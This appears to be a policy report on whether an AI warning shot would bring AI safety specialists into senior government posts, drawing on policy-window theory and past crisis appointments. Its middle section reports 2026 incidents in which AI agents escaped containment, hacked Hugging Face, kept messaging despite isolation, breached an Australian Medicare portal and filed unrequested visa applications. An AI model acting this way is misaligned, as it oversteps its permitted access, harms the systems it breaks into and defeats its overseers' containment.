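# Whether an AI warning shot would open senior government roles to AI safety specialists

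## The question and the argument behind it

In AI safety, the field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, a warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments but not so destructive that it is too late to respond. Many people in the field expect governments to do little until one happens. Some also expect that a frightened government would seek out people who understand the danger and appoint some of them to senior posts. These expectations are separate, because a government could pass a strict law and have existing officials carry it out, or appoint a famous researcher without passing any law.

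The first expectation has critics inside the field. *Warning shots*, a 2026 forum post, describes a widespread assumption that governments will ignore large-scale AI risk until something like Chernobyl or 9/11 happens, and its author has heard many people hope for such an event. The author finds this hope grim and unnecessary, because concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and job losses alone could create the will to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another 2026 post, concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response.

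The second expectation matters most to someone deciding how to spend the next several years. If governments turn to safety experts in a crisis, a researcher can stay in research, build a reputation and expect to be offered a post. If they turn to people they know, a researcher who wants office has to enter government well before the incident, perhaps in a junior job, and give up research time to do it. A public advocate may change how voters and officials understand an incident without ever becoming a candidate for a post. People have to choose among these paths before the incident, because a scientific reputation and a record in government both take years to build. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving describes taking a first government job, at the British AI institute, after ten years in machine learning that included leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. People often ask Irving why,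 many of them because they are considering a similar move.

### Who counts as a specialist

In this report, an AI safety specialist is someone whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI, through technical research, model evaluation or related policy. An insider is someone whom people in power already trust because of earlier work in national security, government, law, finance or industry. One person can be both, and three borderline cases show the limits of these definitions.

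The security chief of an AI laboratory protects the company's systems and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves and spies. That work may well prevent a disaster, but it is mainly corporate cybersecurity, so a security chief who came from an intelligence agency counts as an insider, not an AI safety specialist. A chief who spends most of the week containing the laboratory's own AI agents would count as a specialist.

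Signing open letters about AI risk does not make a machine-learning professor a specialist either, because the definition depends on a person's daily work, not their beliefs. Some professors have moved from general machine learning to safety research and do count, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field whom the AI Security Institute lists on its advisory board.

The former National Security Council official who now works on AI is the hardest of the three to classify. (The council is the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy.) If the work is about out-competing China in chips, this person is only an insider. If it is about preventing severe harm, the person is both an insider and an AI safety specialist, and we could learn little from a later appointment about which of the two was the reason for it. The useful question in that case is whether the president would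 have chosen the same person without the AI safety work.

The definition of a safety specialist must also count only a person's work before the appointment. Otherwise anyone chosen to run a safety institute would automatically qualify. Adam Beaumont, interim director of Britain's institute until August 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Beaumont's successor, as UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), is Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-term government adviser who helped set the institute up. Both came to the job as government insiders rather than safety specialists, though de Zoete's part in founding the institute makes that classification less clear-cut.

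### The offices and the posts

Four government bodies recur in this debate. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, assesses the safety of new AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and its official initials have been CAISSI since autumn 2026. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests leading models before and after release, researches safeguards and advises ministers. The White House science office, formally the Office of Science and Technology Policy, advises the president on science and technology and coordinates federal policy on them. The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the national strategy for it. The three American bodies are no longer clearly separate. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the commerce secretary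 invited Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage CAISI jointly.

"Senior role" can mean very different amounts of power, so it helps to separate three kinds of post.

A decision post lets its holder commit the government. Cabinet secretaries, agency heads and the White House lead on AI hold such posts. The clearest current example is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom President Trump chose in October 2026 to lead a federal AI task force named the Super Intelligence Force. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In December it agreed on deadlines with six companies. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls,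 and minimum standards for those controls are due a month later (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

A technical post, such as head of CAISI, directs expert work but does not set policy. Arvind Raman has been acting head since July 2026, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). His main job is running CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

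Someone in an advisory post can recommend but not decide. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, became vice-chair of UK AISI and security advisor to the British government's AI Taskforce in autumn 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the work as strategic advice on AI safety and security. At the same time, Leung gave up two full-time jobs for personal reasons, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser.

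### The hopeful argument

The expectation that a warning shot would carry specialists into decision posts rests on five premises, which its holders seldom spell out:

1. Officials see the incident as a failure to control AI.
2. They respond by bringing new people into government.
3. Among new people, they prefer those with safety expertise.
4. The government can appoint those people in time.
5. The posts they receive carry authority.

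The first premise determines which profession a government turns to. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says a warning shot succeeds only if people perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was. An engineered virus might carry no sign that an AI model helped design it, in which case a government would call in epidemiologists. If AI agents shut down a power grid, the most likely reaction, according to the same post, would be more spending on AI for cyber defense, which is work for cyber officials. There is also a prior dispute about whether an event was a warning shot at all, which the writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

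Even officials who blame the incident on a loss of control may see no need for newcomers. They can give a sitting official a new title and a larger budget, in which case the second premise fails, however much anyone respects safety research. The third premise can fail separately. A president who wants newcomers might choose a retired general, a former regulator or a technology executive, and could defend any of them as the right person to impose order on an industry.

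The fourth premise concerns timing. Political scientists use the term policy window for a short period in which a problem has enough attention for large changes to pass. An appointee who needs a background investigation or a Senate vote may arrive after the window has closed. Some windows last longer than others. *When have warning shots led to international...* treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a mild early warning shot that opened a window in which several countries founded AI safety institutes. Britain's institute opened a year after the release, which was enough time to recruit researchers. This is the best precedent for the hopeful argument, although the posts created were mostly technical and nobody had been hurt. After an attack or a market collapse, legislators have acted within weeks or days.

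The fifth premise is easy to overlook because a job title can suggest more power than the role has. UK AISI has, by its own account, £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. CAISI is weaker still. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The story also reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and that the government fired one director, Collin Burns, within days of hiring him. A specialist at the head of either body would have a platform and some good data but could not stop the release of a model. Even Clayton's task force has so far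 obtained only voluntary pledges, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The chance that all five premises hold is the product p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5, where each p is the probability of one premise given that the ones before it are true. If every p is 0.9, the product is about 0.59, and if every p is 0.8, it is about 0.33. A single unlikely premise is enough to make the product low. If four premises are certain and the fifth has a probability of 0.2, the product is 0.2. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how someone can find every step plausible and still be wrong to expect the conclusion.

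The product of the five numbers is a lower bound, because a specialist could reach high office another way, such as through a friendship with a president. A worse incident does not raise all five numbers together. It might make the loss of control undeniable and persuade the Senate to move faster, but also make leaders less willing to give power to people they don't know.

The conclusion can also be partly true. If only the fifth premise fails, specialists enter government, but in technical and advisory posts. If the fourth fails, they come late and help carry out a law that others wrote. Either outcome might still justify a career in safety research, though it isn't what people have in mind when they imagine the field's experts in charge.

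### The rival argument

The opposing view starts from the leader's position rather than the nature of the danger. In an emergency, a president or prime minister has to hand over power before there is time to check a stranger's judgment, discretion or loyalty, and a bad choice can be ruinous. The easiest evidence to get about people is having worked with them before, so leaders give power to former colleagues they already trust. Those colleagues come mostly from national security, government, law, finance and industry. Few are safety researchers, because the field is young and most of its members have worked in laboratories, universities and nonprofits.

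A leader can put a familiar lawyer or general in charge and have AI specialists brief that person every morning. The government then gets the specialists' knowledge without the risk of appointing someone unfamiliar. This is the reply to defenders of the hopeful argument who say that the people leaders trust do not understand AI. On this view, a shortage of expertise at the top creates advisory posts, and there is no reason to expect it to create decision-making posts for experts.

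The history of crisis legislation gives the view some support. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm argues that existing proposals, existing relationships and "people who were already trusted" determine almost everything in such laws. The 2008 bank rescue passed in days and was based largely on a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, a law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on more than 80 recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the hack came to light. Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11. gabsherm adds that the legislation came from relationships inside government in all three cases. However, these are three selected examples, and they concern who wrote the laws rather than who received office.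 gabsherm also draws the hopeful conclusion that advocates who prepare early can become trusted themselves.

Clayton's appointment is more relevant. He earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). The Associated Press names three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. All four already held federal office when the president formed the task force, and none is an AI safety specialist.

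The rival argument also has a weakness, because people from any profession can earn a government's trust. Leung came to government from an AI company, helped build UK AISI, and was both an insider and a specialist by the time of the job advising the prime minister. That career fits both arguments. Telling them apart requires finding specialists who had no such standing before a crisis and checking whether any government gave them a decision-making post during it.

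## How officials decide what kind of incident it was

Officials might treat an AI incident as a familiar kind of problem, such as hacking, whereas the hopeful argument assumes they will see it as a failure to control AI. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) that enters a network without permission has done what human hackers do every day, and governments already have offices that deal with hackers. Whoever first describes the incident strongly influences which office handles it, and that office will probably consult its usual experts.

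### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines why some subjects get serious attention in Washington while others wait for decades. It draws on 247 interviews from the late 1970s with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US government. Kingdon argues that problems, proposals and politics each develop on their own schedule. Officials notice problems through statistics, crises and complaints about existing programs. Specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices spend years refining proposals, most of which are dropped because they are impractical or cost too much. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and the campaigns of interest groups. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives somebody with a finished proposal the chance to bring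 all three together. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, attention moves on, or nobody has a workable proposal.

Kingdon also separates a condition, which people put up with, from a problem, which they think the government should do something about. What it should do depends on how people categorize the problem. One example is disabled Americans who could not use public transport. A subsidized taxi or van was the cheap answer if this was a transport problem, but if it was a civil rights problem, the answer was equal access to the same buses and subways as everybody else, at far greater cost. Civil rights lawyers also had a much better claim to be heard if it was a civil rights problem.

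People can also have a proposal ready before a problem comes along that they can attach it to. Kingdon describes how supporters of mass transit presented it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then for pollution, and then for the energy shortage. An agency with legal powers and an interest in technology companies can likewise present those powers as the solution to an AI incident.

Thomas Birkland studied sudden events, which are only one element of Kingdon's account. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater harm to come, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. Birkland writes "potential" because many events meet these conditions and change little. The effect depends largely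 on who had organized beforehand. Seismologists and engineers were already pressing for research and safer buildings, so after an earthquake Congress heard from them about limiting the damage from the next one. There was no comparable community for hurricanes, and discussion centered on relief.

That finding is encouraging for AI safety specialists, who have their own institutes and draft proposals. However, the earthquake experts gained a hearing and research programs, which are much less than a post with decision-making power. The AI incidents of 2026 also don't meet Birkland's last condition, because the companies generally knew about them before the governments did and so could describe what had happened first.

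### The dispute over warning shots

Gwern's claim that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw about an event goes further than either political scientist, because it concerns events that harm hardly anyone, rather than disasters. People can always take such an event as evidence that the danger is small. Gwern's main example is Sydney, the personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023, when it threatened some of its users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so people found them funny. Microsoft patched the chatbot and everyone got used to it. People can also read the near misses of the Cold War either as a run of luck or as evidence that the danger was small, since no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised very little, because only people who already accept the risk will recognize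 the event as a warning shot.

This is convincing for weak systems like Sydney, but less so for incidents with real victims. Gwern's prediction that warning shots would look amateurish, even adorable, has not held up in 2026, though the claim about rival conclusions has held up much better.

Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a related argument about how news of a disaster arrives. Elmore imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it decides their deaths would minimize costs and suffering. Reports come in one hospital at a time, each with a different explanation. A power outage is the first explanation to reach the national news. An IT worker elsewhere suspects a bad firmware update, commentators blame the country's aging health technology, and one victim's family begins to talk of murder. By the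 time investigators find the true cause, many people have settled on another one or stopped following the story. The AI industry may suppress the finding, and even people who accept it may end up debating whether such patients should have been on life support.

Elmore concludes that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have a picture of the danger that it fits. ChatGPT was such a warning for Elmore, who had spent years thinking about what a computer able to hold a conversation would mean. Within months, Elmore left a job in another field and founded PauseAI US.

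One of several readers who replied proposed that people stop "hoping for warning shots" and prepare for windows of opportunity, so that nobody has to wish for deaths. These windows are any moments when policymakers and the public are unusually attentive, whatever the reason. The same reader thought steady persuasion is enough if opinion shifts gradually, but if policy moves in jumps, it helps to have draft bills and the names of suitable people ready. Elmore accepted the suggestions and answered that nobody can use a sudden opening without a movement that has already done the slow work.

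Another reader thought accidents are valuable mainly because they give engineers a real failure to study, as aircraft crashes do for American investigators, and not because they create political will. That would create plenty of work for safety specialists, though nearly all of it in technical posts. A more pessimistic comment was that a disaster can lower the standing of the experts in its subject. It cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, who observed that a large part of the American public turned against vaccines after the Covid pandemic.

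### One break-in, four descriptions

Suppose a foreign-owned billing company uses an AI agent, built on an American laboratory's model, to settle disputed insurance claims. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to get a record it needs and disrupts the scheduling system in the process. Surgeons postpone operations for two days, but nobody dies. Officials could honestly describe this as a cyberattack, a product defect, a foreign operation or a loss of control. The table gives the likely result of each description in the United States.

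| Description | Who would lead | Experts they would call |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The FBI for the investigation; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for helping the hospital | Network investigators, malware analysts, hospital security staff |
| Product defect | The Food and Drug Administration if the software is a medical device; otherwise the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a court | Consumer-protection lawyers, product-safety engineers, expert witnesses |
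| Foreign operation | The National Security Council, with the FBI and the intelligence agencies | Intelligence analysts, country specialists, sanctions lawyers |
| Loss of control | No settled lead; probably the White House task force, with CAISI testing the model | AI safety researchers, model evaluators, the laboratory's own staff |

Officials can more readily treat the incident as a cyberattack at first because governments have already decided who responds to cyberattacks. In the United States, a 2016 directive from President Obama put the FBI in charge of investigating major cyber incidents and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims. The hospital would call people it may already know, and they could start work within hours without any discussion of AI. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, would take a similar role.

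If lawyers treat the break-in as a product defect, they will ask what the laboratory promised and whether it took reasonable care. A model evaluator could testify on whether proper testing would have caught the behavior, but testifying would not give the evaluator a say in what the government does next. If officials treat the break-in as a foreign operation, outside researchers would have even less of a role, because much of the evidence would be secret and closed to most of them.

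Only the loss-of-control description makes AI safety research the central expertise, and it is also the hardest to establish. The hospital's records show that there was an intrusion, but investigators need the billing company's instructions and the laboratory's logs to show that nobody told the agent to do it. Both companies' lawyers will be slow to hand these over. The evidence may take weeks to arrive, and by then another office will be running the case. Britain is somewhat better placed because UK AISI already studies such failures and advises ministers, though the ministers would still decide.

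Even a government that settles on loss of control might still put a familiar cyber official in charge, as the rival argument predicts.

### How officials described the incidents of 2026

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and limited access to it over fears about its hacking ability. At a Senate hearing in June, Democratic senator Mark Warner said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official gave a milder account of the same event in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together, and that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours but could not necessarily have exploited them in that time.

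Both treated it as a national security matter, as did the White House. In June President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for national security risks. Ten days later the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic complied by switching them off for every customer, but disputed that the concern justified the measure. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders also objected, arguing that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely good. The public argument over whether the government had overreacted was therefore largely among cybersecurity people, which is reasonable enough, since nobody had lost control of an AI system.

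In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test. The agents had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 1,206 agents had exchanged messages despite measures to isolate them, and that more than 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI itself used the words "warning shot" in its August report. *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of security and of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

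The company plainly described a loss of control, but others described the event differently. In July, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) called it a cybersecurity incident that the White House was watching. Cris Thomas, of the software-security company Semgrep, told Muncaster that talk of a rogue AI missed the point, because people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. In late September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach as an unfair business practice, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). These descriptions appeared within about ten weeks of the disclosure. The later ones came after OpenAI and METR had published detailed findings, so better evidence did not settle what kind of event it was, much as Gwern would have expected.

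In June, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data about the public health insurance system. It reached public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

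Of the government leaders involved in these cases, Albanese came closest to describing a loss of control, since the speech put an AI agent at the center of the story. But Albanese complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to own up (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). A government can address late notice with a reporting rule and officials to enforce it, without anyone who can explain why the agent went where it did.

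American officials took a similar but harsher line in October. Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's public website. Police in Philadelphia had also received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. The State Department processed none of the applications, and an official there said nobody had hacked its systems. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the response of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton. It called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and made prompt reporting of such incidents "a critical national security obligation" for all AI companies, but specified no penalty. Anthropic's own report called them "unintended model actions". Researchers would study why a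 model took an unintended action, while lawyers and investigators would determine who should answer for a fraudulent one.

### The FTC investigation

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI organizations. Two weeks later it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The focus was possible violations of consumer protection law, according to a person familiar with the inquiry (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify, and people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

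Officials gave inconsistent accounts of when the investigation began. One told the New York Post that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that it began before the Hugging Face incident, which would make it more than two months old. A spokesperson told CBS News that it began in the summer. Constantin (2026) reports these statements in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*. If the FTC did start before the incident, it chose a consumer-protection approach before the year's best-known loss of control occurred, much as supporters of mass transit already had their proposal when the energy shortage began.

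The investigation also covers METR, which *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes as a prominent safety watchdog. Constantin reports that the FTC plans to request information from METR, which is not an accusation. METR's staff had acted as outside experts five weeks earlier, when it published an independent analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but in a consumer-protection case they may be witnesses or even targets. According to Walker, Ferguson has also said that AI companies are trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading firms from smaller competitors. An official who believes this has a reason to distrust safety specialists who raise the alarm, especially those who work closely with the companies.

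### Incidents that would favor safety specialists

The incident most favorable to AI safety specialists would be one that other professions could do little to explain. The records would show that no person had ordered the act and that the agent had acted against clear instructions. The behavior would return after the cyber team had made ordinary security repairs and declared the problem solved. The case for specialists would be stronger if the same thing happened with a second company's models. The harm would be serious and visible within days. The government would also have some reason not to rely on the company's account, so it would need independent people who could examine the model. An agent that kept returning to a power company's control systems after several attempts to remove it would meet most of these conditions.

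Some people in AI safety expect national security officials to react less strongly to a loss of control than to an AI that designs a new weapon of mass destruction, hacks critical infrastructure for somebody or suddenly improves a rival's military. A model that tried to copy itself out of a laboratory might alarm researchers but seem to those officials like an odd fault that the company had caught in time. The incidents that create the most political will would then tend to favor biologists, cyber officials and generals for senior roles. AI safety specialists can make officials more likely to recognize a loss of control by persuading intelligence analysts to include signs of it in the lists of warning signs they prepare for the president, so that a description already exists when such an event happens.

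The Hugging Face incident comes closest to the favorable form of the four incidents in 2026. Nobody ordered the attack, and the agents resumed contact with one another within days of OpenAI's first response. But the victim was a technology company, and the public saw little harm. The Medicare breach and the visa applications also involved agents doing things nobody had asked for, but the consequences were slight and there was a company to blame. Mythos led to the most forceful government measure of the four but involved no loss of control. American officials did not publicly treat loss of control as the main issue in any of these cases.

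Four is a small sample, and it could misleadingly suggest that such events are rare. Walker reports that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Governments have publicly described only a handful of them.

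## Who was given office after past crises

AI incidents have led to too few appointments to show whom governments turn to in a crisis, so older crises are better evidence. Seven crises between 1940 and 2021, ranging from a world war to a website failure, put eleven people into posts that were new or had suddenly become important. In each case, the key factor is what the person already had when appointed, such as years in government, access to secret information, a friend close to the leader or knowledge of the subject.

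If the hopeful argument is right, at least some of the eleven should have come from outside government and been given office because they understood the danger. If the rival argument is right, the leader or someone close to the leader should already have trusted nearly all of them.

### Vannevar Bush and James Killian

On June 12, 1940, with German troops about to enter Paris, the engineer Vannevar Bush met President Roosevelt for about ten minutes and got approval for a committee of scientists to develop weapons. Bush had brought a single page of proposals and expected hard questions, according to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 8* (2015), but Roosevelt told him to mark it as approved. Three days later Roosevelt made him chairman of the new National Defense Research Committee, in a letter Bush had written himself. The committee had its own money and placed more than 200 research contracts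 with educational institutions in its first year. In 1941 Roosevelt put Bush in charge of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and made him personally responsible to the president.

Bush had spent years preparing for those ten minutes. He had worked on submarine detection for the Navy in the First World War. In January 1939 he left MIT, whose president had offered to step aside for him, to run the Carnegie Institution in Washington, because he expected a war and wanted to be near the people who would direct it. By that October he was also chairman of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal aviation research agency. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* describes how Bush modeled his new committee on this agency and had the agency's executive secretary draft the legislation. He reached Roosevelt through Frederic Delano, the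 president's uncle and a Carnegie trustee, and through Harry Hopkins, the president's closest adviser. Political loyalty played no part, since Bush admired Herbert Hoover, the Republican whom Roosevelt had beaten in 1932.

Another group of scientists had received only advisory roles a few months earlier. In October 1939 Roosevelt received a letter signed by Albert Einstein on the possibility of an atomic weapon. He gave the question to a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory that later became CAISI's parent agency. The physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller knew as much about chain reactions as anyone in the country, but they served as consultants. The National Academies' history attributes this to the need for secrecy and a lack of confidence between the administration and the scientific community. When Bush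 took over the committee in June 1940, he removed its military members but also barred foreign-born scientists from joining, according to the Department of Energy's *Vannevar Bush*. All three physicists had come from Hungary, so they remained advisers, first to Briggs and then to Bush, an engineer whom the president trusted.

James Killian's appointment was also less sudden than it looks. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, and 34 days later President Eisenhower named Killian, the president of MIT, to the new post of special assistant for science and technology. According to Time's *Turnabout*, a reporter had asked Eisenhower only weeks before whether he might appoint a science adviser, and he had replied, "I hadn't thought of that."

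Eisenhower had, however, thought a good deal about Killian, whom he had known since he was president of Columbia University. According to Welzenbach's *Science and Technology*, a history of the CIA's science directorate, Eisenhower asked Killian in 1954 to direct a secret study of how the country could protect itself against surprise attack. Killian recruited 42 scientists, who spent 20 weeks in briefings and on field trips and saw all of the nation's defense and intelligence secrets. That autumn Killian and Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, persuaded Eisenhower to build the U-2 spy plane. From January 1956 Killian also chaired a civilian board that oversaw the CIA. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, later called him "our first, and only, choice" for the new job.

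On October 15, 1957, Eisenhower met his Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists that included Killian. Its chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, urged Eisenhower to appoint a full-time adviser, and Killian added that a committee should support the adviser. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, draws on the minutes of that meeting and argues that scientists may never have had more influence on American policy than in the three years that followed.

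Killian's post was still advisory. The Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977) describes his main duty as keeping the president informed about scientific programs and making recommendations. But Killian saw Eisenhower almost every day, and his committee successfully pressed for the creation of NASA, so he had more effect on policy than many officials with the authority to make decisions. This is an important qualification to the fifth premise of the hopeful argument, about the post's authority. A president who wants advice can make an advisory post powerful, but its power then depends entirely on that president.

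### Homeland security, banking and cybersecurity

Nine days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, would run a new White House office for homeland security. Stateline's *Bush Taps Pennsylvania Governor to Be Home Security Czar* (2001) reports that the two men had been friends since 1980, that Ridge had spent 12 years in Congress, and that Bush had seriously considered him for vice president. An administration official told Stateline that Ridge's combat service in Vietnam might be his most important qualification.

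Bush gave his own reasons for choosing Ridge when Ridge took the oath on October 8. In the White House's *Gov. Ridge Sworn-In to Lead Homeland Security* (2001), he called Ridge a chief executive who could draw the best out of people, a decorated veteran and a patriot. On terrorism, he mentioned only that Ridge had seen its effects in the Pennsylvania field where one of the hijacked planes had crashed. Those qualities suited the job, which was to coordinate work already spread among the CIA, the FBI, the military and the states. These agencies had plenty of terrorism experts but lacked somebody with enough standing to make them cooperate.

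The financial crisis of 2008 brought two appointments. On October 6, 21 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson chose Neel Kashkari, 35, to run the government's $700 billion rescue fund. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Kashkari Appointed Interim Assistant Secretary for Financial Stability* shows that he had joined the department in July 2006 as Paulson's senior adviser. Before that he had been a banker at Goldman Sachs, which Paulson once ran, and before that an engineer working on technology for space telescopes. In the spring of 2008 he had also helped write a Treasury contingency plan for rescuing the banks.

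Few people outside the Treasury had heard of Kashkari. At his confirmation hearing for another Treasury post in June, the chairman of the Senate banking committee had stumbled over both his names (The Washington Times, 2008). Of the eleven people, he had perhaps the least management experience and the closest working relationship with the person who appointed him.

Timothy Geithner's case was almost the reverse. President-elect Obama announced him as the next Treasury secretary on November 24, 2008, although they hardly knew each other. In an interview in Michigan Public's *For Geithner, Financial Crisis Was Like Landing A Burning Plane* (2014), Geithner said Obama had raised the possibility of the job at their first meeting, and that he had tried hard to talk Obama out of it. He thought there were better choices, and that his part in the decisions already made would complicate Obama's efforts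 to rebuild confidence.

Obama chose Geithner anyway. The New York Fed's *Timothy F. Geithner* (2009) lists 13 years at the Treasury under three presidents, two at the International Monetary Fund and five as head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to Federal Reserve History's *Timothy F. Geithner*, by late 2008 he had spent months handling failing banks alongside Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. Someone new would have had to learn the details of those rescues while the banks were still in danger. Brooksley Born, a former regulator who had warned about financial derivatives a decade earlier, received neither post.

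Chris Inglis became the first National Cyber Director after the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence got into American government networks through a software update. He had been deputy director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, from 2006 to 2014. He had also sat on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the government body whose recommendations gabsherm uses to show that crisis laws draw on earlier proposals. One of those recommendations, which Inglis helped to make, was to create the office of National Cyber Director.

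SolarWinds is a fairly weak example of a crisis leading to an appointment, because the post of National Cyber Director would have existed without it. Both houses of Congress had already passed the bill creating the post when the hack became public on December 13, 2020. President Biden nominated Inglis the following April, and the Senate confirmed him in June. The hack may have made the post more urgent and strengthened the case for a veteran of the intelligence agencies.

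### HealthCare.gov and the vaccine programs

The failure of HealthCare.gov in October 2013 is the closest of these crises to a purely technical accident. The website, where Americans were supposed to buy health insurance under Obama's main domestic reform, barely worked. Three weeks after the launch, the administration put Jeffrey Zients in charge of the repairs. Zients was a former chief executive, not a software engineer. He had joined the administration in 2009 as its chief performance officer, had served as acting budget director, and was about to become the president's chief economic adviser. KFF Health News' *The White House Names Zients To Be Healthcare.gov Fixer* quotes a New York Times report that the administration "did not look far".

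Zients ran the HealthCare.gov rescue, although CBS News' *Administration enlists former CEO to help fix HealthCare.gov* describes his formal role as giving the health department short-term advice, assessments and recommendations. When he left in December, several members of Congress pressed for an outside expert to replace him, and the administration chose Kurt DelBene, who had led Microsoft's Office division. KFF Health News' *Ex-Microsoft Exec Takes Over Healthcare.gov Fixes* notes that DelBene had spent two decades managing large technical teams. Although he was an outsider, he already had a connection to Washington through his wife, a Democratic member of Congress.

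Mikey Dickerson was the engineer among them. He had spent most of the previous eight years at Google, keeping its websites running, and he joined the rescue in mid-October 2013 as one of five people on a team the White House had put together. FedTech (2014) reports that he worked for several months as an independent contractor to two of the companies responsible for the site. In August 2014 Obama made him the first head of the US Digital Service, a new unit that repaired government technology. The White House's announcement, *Improving and Simplifying Digital Services*, said the unit would build on the approach that had worked for HealthCare.gov. Dickerson had recruited more than 150 people by 2016, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Mikey Dickerson, Administrator U.S. Digital Service* (2016).

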